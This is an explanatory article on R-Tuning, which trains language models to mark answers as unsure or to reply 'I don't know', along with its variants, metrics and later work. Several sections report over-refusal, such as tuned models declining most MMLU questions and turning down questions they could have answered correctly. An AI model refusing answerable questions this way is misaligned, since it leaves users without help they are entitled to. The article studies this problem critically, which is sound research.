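# R-Tuning: training language models to say when they do not know

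## How R-Tuning trains a model to say when it is unsure

R-Tuning (Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning) trains a large language model to signal when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) come to store many facts. Parametric knowledge is what the model can recall from those weights alone, without a document in the prompt. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example questions paired with the responses they want.

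Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. When asked where an obscure person was born, a model will often name a plausible city. Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) trace models' tendency to guess to instruction tuning. They start from earlier findings that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pre-training and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it the format of a response. The people who write tuning examples do not check what a particular model can recall, so some of the answers require knowledge that is not stored in its parameters. Training the model to give those answers anyway mostly teaches it the habit of answering. They write that conventional tuning "inadvertently teaches it to guess rather than admit its ignorance", and a model trained without any "I don't know"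 responses is unlikely to produce one later.

This can only be part of the explanation. In the paper's experiments, models with no instruction tuning still answered most of a set of unanswerable questions, even when the prompt allowed them to refuse. The paper's literature review also lists other causes, including false or outdated text in the training data and tuning that favours responses people like over true ones. But the diagnosis still suggests a simple remedy, which is to keep the questions in the tuning set and change the responses. R-Tuning does this, whereas most work on hallucination at the time either fetched documents for the model to read or checked its answers afterwards.

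The paper's nine authors worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They posted it in November 2023 with the subtitle "Teaching Large Language Models to Refuse Unknown Questions". Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) is the version in the proceedings of NAACL, a major conference on language processing held in Mexico City in June 2024. Its subtitle is "Instructing Large Language Models to Say 'I Don't Know'". The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the conference. NVIDIA's profile page *Shizhe Diao* lists an Outstanding Paper award from NAACL 2024 for Diao, who joined the company in June 2024, but does not name the paper.

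### Splitting the training questions

R-Tuning starts with an ordinary tuning set D of n question–answer pairs, (q₁, a₁) to (qₙ, aₙ). Before any tuning, the model answers every question once. A program compares each output with the label, which is the correct answer in the dataset. Questions whose outputs match their labels go into the certain set, D1, and the rest go into the uncertain set, D0.

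Two questions from the paper's case study illustrate the split. "Where is Lion Air headquartered?" has the label Jakarta, and "Where was Blaine Willenborg born?" has the label Miami. If the starting model outputs "Jakarta" and "New York", as a conventionally tuned model did in the paper, the Lion Air question goes into D1 and the Willenborg question goes into D0.

The result depends on both the model and the questions, since a larger model will usually get some questions right that a smaller one misses. Anyone who applies the method to a new model therefore has to rebuild the training data, which is why the script in the *R-Tuning* code repository takes the starting model's name as an input. Zhang and colleagues built separate splits for OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, three openly available models from 2023 with roughly 3, 7 and 13 billion weights.

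### The padding version

In the main form of R-Tuning, every training example keeps its correct answer, including those in D0. R-Tuning then "pads" each example by adding a fixed question after the answer: "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The text ends with "I am sure" for questions in D1 and "I am unsure" for questions in D0.

Fine-tuning on these texts is otherwise standard. The training objective is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that actually come next:

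L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token, P is the probability the model assigned to it given everything before it, and T is the number of tokens in the sum. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so training shifts the weights most for the tokens the model rated least likely. R-Tuning computes the loss only on the response, which consists of the answer and the certainty words. The original question serves only as context. On the Willenborg example, training raises the probability of "Miami" after the question and of "unsure" at the end.

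The training run itself is short: one pass through the data, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and four examples per batch.

When the tuned model receives a new question, it first generates an answer. A program then appends the certainty question and the words "I am" to that answer, and the model completes the sentence with "sure" or "unsure". The model can express only these two verdicts, a limitation the authors acknowledge; they would have preferred a stated percentage. However, the probability the model assigns to "sure" provides a graded score, and in their evaluation the authors take a weighted average of this probability and the probability of the answer itself.

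A model tuned this way always answers. It still outputs "New York" for Willenborg's birthplace, and it abstains only in that a user, or a program between the user and the model, can discard answers marked "unsure". The paper's two subtitles, about refusing questions and saying "I don't know", fit the replacement version better.

Every answer in the padded examples is correct, so the model never sees "I am unsure" after a mistake. Whether an example ends in "I am sure" or "I am unsure" depends on whether the starting model happened to get the question right. The wording of the certainty question suggests a check on the answer just given, but the training is closer to teaching the model to predict whether a question is of a sort the starting model gets wrong. That prediction can still be useful, since wrong answers cluster on such questions. But nothing in the training data shows the model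 how to catch a mistake on a question it could normally answer.

### The replacement version

The alternative version, which the paper calls R-Tuning-R, replaces each correct answer in D0 with one of 16 stock phrases, such as "The answer is unknown", "It is impossible to know" or "I'm not sure". Examples in D1 consist of the question and its label, with no certainty words. The phrases come from earlier work on unanswerable questions, with many included for variety.

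The table shows the finished training text for both questions. The words in italics stand for the fixed question about internal knowledge.

| Version | Known question (D1) | Unknown question (D0) |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Q: Where is Lion Air headquartered?, A: Jakarta, *certainty question* I am sure. | Q: Where was Blaine Willenborg born?, A: Miami, *certainty question* I am unsure. |
| Replacement | Q: Where is Lion Air headquartered?, A: Jakarta. | Q: Where was Blaine Willenborg born?, A: It is not known. |

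With the replacement version, the model abstains in a single step and the user never sees the guess. In the case study, the model tuned this way answered the Willenborg question with "It is not known." This version also follows the paper's diagnosis more closely. If the problem with conventional tuning is that it pushes a model to complete answers it cannot recall, the replacement version removes that push for every question in D0, whereas the padding version keeps it and only adds a warning.

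Zhang and colleagues nevertheless made padding their main method, for two reasons. Replacement throws away the correct answers in D0, which the model might have learned from. And a model that outputs either an answer or a stock phrase doesn't rank its answers by certainty, so the developer gets one fixed trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes. With padding, the developer can adjust that trade-off by moving a threshold on the probability of "sure". Replacement can also mislead readers, because "It is not known" is literally false when a person is known to have been born in Miami. Several of the 16 phrases, such as "There is no definitive answer" and "There is much debate", have this problem because they were originally meant for questions that nobody can answer.

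The authors also tried a compromise, which they call min-loss training. They split the training data in half and train in two stages. The first stage resembles the replacement version: the model learns to complete "The answer is" with the label if it originally answered correctly, and with "unknown" if it did not. In the second stage, the program computes two losses for each question, one for the correct answer and one for "unknown", and trains on whichever is smaller:

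min(L(predict, GT), L(predict, IDK))

GT stands for the ground truth, or label, and IDK for "I don't know". A label may run to several tokens, so only its first token counts. Training reinforces whichever of the two responses the model currently gives the higher probability. If the model gives "Miami" a probability of 0.3 and "unknown" a probability of 0.6, the losses are 1.20 and 0.51, so it trains towards "unknown". If the probabilities were reversed, it would train towards "Miami", the label. This method remained a side experiment. It helped the smallest model on familiar kinds of question but did worse than plain replacement for the two larger models on unfamiliar ones.

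### The entropy version

Both versions so far need the correct answer to every question to make the split. The entropy version, R-Tuning-U, uses the consistency of the model's answers instead. The starting model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks others. If the ten answers agree, the model is presumably drawing on something stable, and if they vary widely, it is probably guessing.

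Entropy puts a number on the scatter. If pⱼ is the share of the ten samples that gave answer j, then

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

If seven of ten sampled answers to a question are "New York", two are "Boston" and one is "Miami", the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The corresponding entropy terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which sum to about 0.80. The entropy can range from 0, when all ten answers are identical, to 2.30, when all ten are different.

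R-Tuning then ranks all the training questions by entropy, puts the most uncertain half into D0 and the rest into D1, and adds the certainty words as before. A question's label therefore depends on how its score compares with the others in the dataset. With a score of 0.80, this question is labeled "unsure" if most of the others score lower, but the same ten answers would get it labeled "sure" in a harder dataset where most score higher.

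The advantage of this version is that it splits the questions without an answer key, but the model has to generate more answers. For the 5,575 training questions from ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, ten samples per question means 55,750 answers, while the standard split needs 5,575. Always labelling half the questions "unsure" is also arbitrary. A model that could answer nine in ten questions would still learn to say "unsure" on half of them. A model that could answer only two in ten would learn to say "sure" on half of them, so at least 30% of all the questions would be labelled "sure" even though the model gets them wrong.

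A model can also be consistently wrong. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten, and the entropy version will then mark the question as "sure". Comparing the answer with the label would have caught the error. Counting distinct strings can cause the opposite mistake, because it treats "the US" and "the United States" as disagreement. Later work on semantic entropy addresses this by grouping answers by meaning.

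### Where the split can go wrong

The model learns about its own limits only from the labels "sure" and "unsure", so any labeling errors carry over into training. The standard version bases each label on a single answer. If that answer is sampled randomly, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time still has a 40% chance of landing in D0, the "unsure" set. Zhang and colleagues remove this randomness by setting the temperature to 0, but a question on which the correct answer was almost as likely as the wrong one chosen still gets the same label as a question on which the correct answer was very unlikely. Similar questions can therefore get opposite labels, and this conflict became one of the main problems that later work tried to fix.

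Multiple-choice questions are worse, because a model can be right by luck. The R-Tuning datasets include MMLU, a test with four options per question that covers 57 subjects from law to computer science. The program restricts the model to a single token and takes whichever option letter has the highest probability, so the model cannot decline to choose. Before tuning, LLaMA-13B got about 41% of the MMLU test questions right in the subjects used for training. If a model either knows the answer or picks at random, LLaMA-13B knew about 22% of the answers and guessed another 19 or 20% correctly. Nearly half of the questions in its certain set would then be lucky guesses labeled "sure". OpenLLaMA-3B scored 21%, below the 25% expected from random choice, so its certain set for MMLU must consist almost entirely of lucky guesses. The assumption is too simple, because real models can fall between knowing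 and guessing, but the problem is clearly large for weak models.

For questions with free-form answers, the program checks whether the first few tokens of the output contain the label. R-Tuning uses this check instead of an exact match because the models' phrasing could not be fully controlled. The check is reasonable for labels like "Jakarta", but it marks a correct answer wrong if the answer comes after a long preamble or uses a synonym. It also marks "French or English" correct when the label is "French".

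Some of the datasets are also poor tests of parametric knowledge. HotpotQA, whose questions require reasoning across several documents, includes those documents in the prompt. FEVER and WiCE, in which the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, include the evidence. A correct answer on these datasets may show that the model can read the passage, but it is weak evidence of what the model could recall without it. R-Tuning still adds a question about whether the model answered from its "internal knowledge".

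R-Tuning reports two checks that the split captures something real. The first uses each starting model to compute perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, on the questions alone. Perplexity was lower for D1 than for D0 in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. For LLaMA-7B, it averaged 46 for D1 and 52 for D0 on ParaRel, and 22 and 116 on MMLU. The second check put each question to a different model, GPT-3.5-turbo, five times and measured the entropy of its answers. Entropy was also lower for D1 in 13 of 15 cases. With the ParaRel split made by LLaMA-13B, it was 0.44 for D1 and 0.74 for D0.

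The second result can be interpreted in two ways. If a model from another company also wavers on the questions in D0, those questions are hard in general, and a tuned model could do fairly well by learning to recognise hard questions without learning much about the gaps in its own knowledge. A more direct test would check whether the relevant facts appear in the model's pre-training text. The paper lists this option among its limitations and leaves it for later because of the computation it would require.

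## What the original experiments found about errors, refusals and calibration

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B using nine datasets. All three models answer far fewer factual questions correctly than current models, so the differences between training methods matter more than the absolute scores.

In the single-task experiments, each model was trained on one dataset, either ParaRel or MMLU. ParaRel's questions fall into 31 domains, such as a person's field of work. The models were trained on 5,575 questions from the first 15 domains, then tested separately on 5,584 other questions from those domains and 13,974 questions from the remaining 16. MMLU was split by subject in a similar way. In the multi-task experiments, each model was trained on a mixture of ParaRel, MMLU, WiCE, HotpotQA and FEVER. The tests covered all five, plus HaluEval-QA, a question-answering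 dataset that was not in the mixture. Three other datasets, SelfAware, FalseQA and NEC, supplied only questions with no correct answer.

The paper mainly compares R-Tuning with ordinary tuning, which trains the same starting model on the same questions and correct answers, but without certainty words or refusals. It reports one score per model and test, with no repeated runs, so small differences may be noise.

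### The three scores

Accuracy on answered questions is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model answered. A model can raise this score by refusing difficult questions, so the score means little without coverage, the share of all questions that the model answered.

Average precision (AP) applies to models that answer everything and attach a confidence to each answer. A program ranks the answers from most to least confident and calculates

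AP = Σ [R(k) − R(k−1)] × P(k)

Here P(k) is the share of the top k answers that are correct, and R(k) is the share of all the correct answers that appear in the top k. R(k) rises only when the k-th answer is correct, so AP is the average of P(k) over the positions of the correct answers. Take five ranked answers, three of them correct:

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | P(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | correct | 1/1 |
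| 2 | 0.90 | correct | 2/2 |
| 3 | 0.70 | wrong | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.60 | correct | 3/4 |
| 5 | 0.30 | wrong | 3/5 |

The correct answers are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.917, or 91.7 on the percentage scale used in the paper. If the two wrong answers had come first, AP would have been 47.8. AP also depends on how many answers are right. In a large test, a model that ranked its answers at random would have an AP close to its plain accuracy, so a model can raise its AP by answering more questions correctly, even if it is no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

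Expected calibration error (ECE) checks the confidence values themselves. A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 answers with a confidence of 0.5 and gets 40% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Halving every confidence would leave AP unchanged but usually change ECE a lot.

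### What refusal costs

The paper reports coverage for the replacement version, which answers "I don't know" outright. On familiar ParaRel questions, LLaMA-7B tuned this way answered 44.11% of the questions and got 85.95% of those right. It therefore answered 37.9% of all questions correctly and 6.2% incorrectly, and refused the remaining 55.9%. After ordinary tuning, the same model got 63.72% right and 36.28% wrong. The replacement version thus gave about 30 fewer wrong answers and about 26 fewer correct ones per hundred questions.

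The same calculation for the two larger models gives the following percentages of all questions. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Refused | Ordinary tuning: right | Ordinary tuning: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel, familiar | 38 | 6 | 56 | 64 | 36 |
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel, unfamiliar | 20 | 9 | 72 | 43 | 57 |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU, familiar | 4 | 5 | 90 | 33 | 67 |
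| LLaMA-7B, MMLU, unfamiliar | 7 | 6 | 87 | 39 | 61 |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, familiar | 38 | 6 | 56 | 67 | 33 |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, unfamiliar | 23 | 7 | 70 | 42 | 58 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, familiar | 24 | 18 | 57 | 43 | 57 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, unfamiliar | 33 | 16 | 52 | 51 | 49 |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. On ParaRel, it looks reasonable for many uses. On MMLU, LLaMA-7B refused about nine questions in ten, and more than half of its answers in the familiar subjects were wrong. OpenLLaMA-3B did worse. It refused 94% of familiar MMLU questions and 98% of unfamiliar ones, and was no more accurate than guessing on the questions it answered.

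The refusals on familiar ParaRel questions were far from random. Before any tuning, LLaMA-7B got 37.79% of all these questions right, but 72.23% of the ones that the replacement version of R-Tuning later chose to answer. The R-Tuning model therefore refused only about 16% of the questions that the untuned model had answered correctly. Judged by what ordinary tuning could achieve, however, it refused far too many. The ordinarily tuned model got 63.72% of all the questions right, while the R-Tuning model attempted only 44.11%. The R-Tuning model must therefore have refused some questions that the ordinarily tuned model answered correctly, and these made up at least 19.6% of the full set.

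OpenLLaMA-3B was much worse at selecting which unfamiliar ParaRel questions to answer. With R-Tuning, it refused 59% of them and got 44% of the rest right. With ordinary tuning, it answered all of them and got 39% right.

Accuracy can be misleading without coverage, the share of questions a model answers. With min-loss training, the compromise between the correct answer and "unknown", LLaMA-13B was right on 60% of the unfamiliar ParaRel questions it answered, compared with 76% with plain replacement. But it answered 56% of the questions with min-loss training and 30% with plain replacement, so min-loss training produced more correct answers (34 per hundred questions against 23) and more wrong ones (22 against 7). Neither result is simply better, and a fair comparison would hold coverage equal.

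### How well the padding version ranks its answers

The main score for the padding version is average precision (AP). Zhang and colleagues ranked that version's answers by combining the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure", but did not give the weights. They ranked the ordinarily tuned model's answers by the answer's probability alone.

In the single-task experiments, the padding version had a higher AP than ordinary tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but most of the gaps were small. It lost on unfamiliar ParaRel questions at 7B, by 3.5 points, and on unfamiliar MMLU subjects at 3B. On familiar ParaRel questions, it led by less than half a point at every model size (93.64 against 93.32 for LLaMA-7B). The large gains all came with LLaMA-13B, where it led by 13 points on unfamiliar ParaRel questions and by 17 and 10 points on familiar and unfamiliar MMLU subjects. The paper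 takes this as a sign that the method improves with scale. But part of the 13-point gain on ParaRel comes from an odd drop in the baseline, since ordinary tuning scored 78.08 on the unfamiliar questions with LLaMA-7B and only 64.12 with the larger LLaMA-13B.

The multi-task results are more mixed. Each cell gives the AP of the padding version first and of ordinary tuning second.

| Test | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
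|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 69.8 / 69.6 | 77.5 / 77.9 | 77.7 / 72.7 |
| MMLU | 24.4 / 24.4 | 54.2 / 63.9 | 73.8 / 75.0 |
| WiCE | 56.7 / 61.1 | 55.0 / 65.5 | 71.1 / 67.2 |
| HotpotQA | 46.5 / 36.9 | 57.6 / 41.9 | 58.0 / 44.8 |
| FEVER | 94.2 / 85.4 | 93.3 / 88.2 | 95.2 / 95.0 |
| HaluEval-QA | 73.9 / 72.1 | 77.2 / 76.2 | 80.4 / 75.7 |
| Average | 61.1 / 58.2 | 69.1 / 68.9 | 76.0 / 71.7 |

R-Tuning raises the average from 71.71 to 76.03 at 13B but by only 0.17 points at 7B. Ordinary tuning matches or beats it on MMLU at every size, and beats it on WiCE for the two smaller models. Much of the overall gain comes from HotpotQA. Without that dataset, R-Tuning's advantage at 13B shrinks from 4.3 points to 2.5, and ordinary tuning leads by about 3 points at 7B. The paper's claim that R-Tuning "consistently outperforms" the baselines is true of the averages but not of every dataset.

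### Calibration

The calibration results come from the entropy version, which labels each training question by how much ten sampled answers to it vary. On familiar ParaRel questions, LLaMA-7B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.057 after this training, compared with 0.250 after ordinary tuning. The entropy version had the lower ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test, although the difference was small for OpenLLaMA-3B on familiar MMLU subjects (0.212 compared with 0.246).

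However, the two models' confidences were calculated differently. The entropy version's confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. For the ordinarily tuned model, the researchers sampled ten answers and used the share that matched the most common one, so seven matching answers gave a confidence of 0.7. They could have used the probability of that model's answer, as they did for AP, but the paper reports no ECE calculated that way. The lower ECE may therefore reflect the change in how confidence was computed as much as the training.

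Vote share also looks like a weak baseline. Ranking the ordinary LLaMA-7B's answers to familiar ParaRel questions by vote share gave an AP of 87.92, while ranking them by answer probability gave 93.32. Probability gave the higher AP in 8 of the 12 combinations. R-Tuning describes as surprising its finding that learning uncertainty in training beats measuring it directly at test time, but the size of that advantage depends on the baseline. The entropy version's AP on these questions was 94.39, which is 6.5 points above vote share but only about one point above answer probability.

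Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that learning to predict "sure" or "unsure" changes the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes to produce each token. These states would carry information about confidence, which might help the model answer easier questions. In support, they report that the entropy version usually got more answers right than the ordinary model, by as much as 7.6 points, but they did not examine the hidden states.

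One test in the R-Tuning paper suggests that the certainty words contribute less than this account implies. The paper ranked the ordinary LLaMA-7B's most common answers to the familiar ParaRel questions by the probability of "sure" that the entropy-version model gave each one. AP was 73.05, well below the 87.92 from ranking the same answers by vote share. About 63% of the answers were correct, so a random ranking would have scored around 63. The probability of "sure" did carry some information, but much of the entropy version's own high AP probably comes from something else, most likely the answer probability. The signal may also work better on the answers of the model that learned it.

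On ParaRel, the entropy version was less well calibrated on unfamiliar domains than on familiar ones at every model size. LLaMA-7B's calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.132, and LLaMA-13B had an average confidence of 61% but got 48% of the answers right. On MMLU, by contrast, the calibration error was lower on unfamiliar subjects for OpenLLaMA-3B and LLaMA-13B, and almost the same for LLaMA-7B.

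### Questions that nobody can answer

The experiments included three sets of unanswerable questions. FalseQA contains questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. NEC contains questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of an animal called the Leogoteo. SelfAware contains questions with no settled answer. Models trained with the padding version refused 87% to 99% of these questions, depending on the model and dataset, and those trained with the replacement version refused 98% or more. Models with ordinary tuning refused 1% to 35%, and untuned models refused 2% to 28%, even though their prompts allowed them to refuse.

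A program that refused every question would score 100% on this test. Ruling out blanket refusal would have required testing similar questions that do have answers, which all three datasets include. SelfAware, introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), has 2,337 answerable questions chosen for their similarity to its 1,032 unanswerable ones. NEC, from *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), matches 2,078 questions about invented things with 2,072 about real ones. That paper, which shares two authors with R-Tuning, also used FalseQA with its 2,365 answerable controls.

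Liu and colleagues scored models by subtracting the refusal rate on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones. GPT-4, the best model they tested, refused 65% of the unanswerable questions and 12% of the answerable ones, a gap of 53 points. R-Tuning refused unanswerable questions much more often than GPT-4, but its gap cannot be computed without its refusal rate on answerable ones. Blanket refusal is a realistic worry because the replacement version refused about nine in ten ordinary MMLU questions with LLaMA-7B.

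*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions accompanied by retrieved documents, uses matched questions to show that a model can get better at abstaining while getting worse at answering. Training a 3B model with Trust-Align, a different method from R-Tuning, raised its rate of correct abstention from 36% to 89%. But the model then attempted only 44% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 49% to 23%.

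Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that SelfAware labels a question such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every model, whatever the model knows. A model can recognise such a question through reading comprehension, without knowing which facts it can recall, so it is unclear what these datasets measure.

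### Whether refusal is a transferable skill

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill", a general ability that does not depend on the task and improves with training on several tasks. Their multi-task results are weak evidence for this. About three quarters of the multi-task training questions come from HotpotQA, FEVER and WiCE, the datasets with evidence in the prompt, so they do not isolate what the model knows from its parameters. HaluEval-QA, the only unseen dataset in the multi-task AP tests, has the same problem because it supplies a passage of background knowledge. Multi-task training also did not clearly help on ParaRel. LLaMA-13B had an AP of 77.69 there after multi-task training, compared with 94.44 on the familiar domains and 77.30 on the unfamiliar ones after training on ParaRel alone.

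The unfamiliar domains of ParaRel are a better test because the prompts contain no evidence. The replacement version transferred to those domains for the two larger models. With it, LLaMA-13B got 76% of the questions it chose to answer right, compared with 42% of all the questions after ordinary tuning. But the new questions have the same short factual form as the training questions.

On familiar domains, a model's mistakes can often be predicted from the question alone, without any information about what the model knows. Using R-Tuning's version of ParaRel, Seo and colleagues trained a predictor to judge whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer each question correctly. The predictor saw only the question, encoded by a separate model with 22.7 million weights. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random question LLaMA got right above a random one it got wrong, was 82.6%, where guessing gives 50%.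 This is possible because some kinds of question are harder than others, and some have several correct answers of which ParaRel lists only one. On unfamiliar domains, the predictor's AUROC fell to 57.6%. A predictor that read LLaMA's hidden states also fell, from 88.8% to 70.3%, but its lead over the question-only predictor grew from 6.2 to 12.7 points. So the model has some usable information about its own knowledge, though less than tests on familiar domains suggest.

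Training a model to refuse when it would make one kind of mistake can also fail to make it refuse when it would make another, even on similar questions. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated wrong answers that have little connection to the subject from those that a strong association produces, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. They then trained LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 wrong answers of the first kind, replaced by refusals, and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged, a method close to R-Tuning's replacement version. The tuned model refused 82% of new questions of the kind it had been trained to refuse, but only 28% of those where an association misled it. That was about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had originally answered correctly.

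Studies have produced conflicting results on whether abstention learned on one task transfers to another. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), Zhou, Jin and colleagues trained models to reply "No Answer" to questions about dated events when the accompanying text did not settle them. After supervised training, a 7B model correctly abstained on 1,062 of 1,531 unanswerable questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, up from 193. On MMLU, correct abstentions rose only from 17 to 42 out of about 240, and wrongful abstentions also increased. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own responses instead of giving it text to imitate, a 1.5B model's correct abstentions on SQuAD fell from 1,266 to 11. Transfer seems to have been best when the new task also paired a question with a passage.

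Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) report a better outcome in *Abstain-R1*. They trained a 3B model on supervised examples from many fields, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained model improved on its starting model on two established benchmarks, Abstain-QA and SelfAware. However, their method targets questions that lack necessary information, so the results are only indirect evidence about gaps in what a model can recall.

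The strongest challenge to the meta-skill claim is a reinforcement-learning experiment from December 2025. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

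This training differed from R-Tuning. The short-answer part gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and nothing for a wrong answer, with a small penalty for bad formatting. The unanswerable training questions were mathematics problems, and the training did not sort factual questions into certain and uncertain sets or supply refusals as target text. The result therefore does not show that R-Tuning would fail in the same way, but it does show that a model's abstention can depend on a particular instruction. The padding version of R-Tuning also depends on a fixed prompt, its certainty question. The replacement version needs no such prompt, but Zhang and colleagues do not report whether its models still refuse when a question is asked differently.

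## Why these models refuse too much, and attempts to fix the training labels

Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could have answered correctly, which is known as over-refusal. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that after training on labels based only on correctness, a model's share of right answers fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They trace the problem to two kinds of contradiction in the training labels and propose CRaFT, a method that selects examples to avoid these contradictions.

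### Two conflicts in the labels

The first kind, static conflict, occurs when similar questions receive opposite labels. Suppose a model can correctly name the birthplace of one minor tennis player but not of another. It is then trained to answer the first question with a city name and the second with "I don't know". Because its internal representations of the two questions are almost the same, the tuned model may refuse both questions.

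To measure this, Zhu, Ma and colleagues compared questions using the values each one produced in the model's last hidden layer. For every question labeled "I don't know", they found the most similar question that kept its answer, and counted a conflict if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.97 (two vectors pointing the same way have a similarity of 1). Conflicts were common across the models and datasets they tested, but substantially less so when they also used the model's certainty to choose examples.

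The paper's explanation is that correctness can change abruptly between similar questions while certainty changes smoothly. Its appendix attributes the abrupt change to discontinuities in softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, but softmax is continuous. The jump comes from the cutoff, because two questions with nearly equal scores get opposite labels if they fall on opposite sides of it. Dropping borderline cases is still a sensible remedy.

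Dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what a model can answer, while the labels are based only on what the starting model could answer. The model may become able to answer a question during training even though the question is still labeled "I don't know". To test for such changes, the researchers briefly trained LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions it already answered correctly with near certainty, a step they call rehearsal training. The starting model gave the correct option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 questions. After rehearsal on 1,000 examples, that probability was higher on 3,571 of those 5,175 questions (69%).

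That figure probably overstates the problem, since it includes rises as small as 0.10 to 0.11, which do not make a question answerable. On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, rehearsal on 1,000 examples raised it for only 12% of the low-scoring questions. Small shifts often leave this measure unchanged, and some of the rises may be sampling noise.

### How CRaFT selects examples

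CRaFT builds its training set in four steps:

1. The starting model answers every question, and a program records correctness and certainty. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability of the right option, and certainty is high when the probability is concentrated on one option. For open questions, the model gives ten answers. Correctness is the share that are right, and certainty is their average similarity to one another.
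2. Rehearsal training produces a temporary copy of the model. The program tests the copy on the same questions and calculates how much correctness changed.
3. Questions above a correctness threshold become candidates for keeping their answers. Questions below it become candidates for "I don't know" only if their correctness fell during rehearsal. The program discards the others.
4. The program keeps the most certain candidates from the answered group and the least certain from the "I don't know" group, then fine-tunes the original model on them.

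With a threshold of 0.5, a question whose correctness rises from 0.3 to 0.4 is dropped. A question whose correctness falls from 0.3 to 0.2 remains a candidate, and gets the "I don't know" label if the model's answers to it vary enough.

When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question, its certainty is high, so the last step is unlikely to put that question in the "I don't know" set, and the model gets little practice in refusing it.

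### Fewer errors, but also fewer right answers

Zhu, Ma and colleagues compare models with a Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS). They plot each model as a point, with its share of right answers c on one axis and its share of wrong answers w on the other. The starting model is at (c₀, w₀) and a perfect model at (1, 0). The score divides the cross product of the tuned and starting models' vectors by the cross product of the perfect and starting models' vectors:

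THS = (c × w₀ − w × c₀) / (1 × w₀ − 0 × c₀) = c − w × (c₀/w₀)

The score is therefore the share right minus the share wrong, with each wrong answer weighted by the starting model's ratio of right to wrong answers, so the starting model always scores 0.

These are the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, as percentages of all questions. The models tested on Natural Questions were trained on TriviaQA.

| Method | MMLU: right / wrong | MMLU: THS | Natural Questions: right / wrong | Natural Questions: THS |
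|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.8 / 33.1 | 0 | 40.3 / 59.7 | 0 |
| Prompt permitting refusal | 50.0 / 17.0 | 15.6 | 31.1 / 38.6 | 5.0 |
| Correctness-based labels | 63.9 / 21.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 / 25.6 | −0.1 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 34.0 | 19.0 / 27.5 | 0.4 |

The correctness-based baseline is the replacement version of R-Tuning with a different mix of examples. The baseline and CRaFT both used four "I don't know" training examples for every answered one. R-Tuning's ordinary split would have contained roughly two answered examples for every "I don't know", because the starting model gets about two thirds of MMLU questions right.

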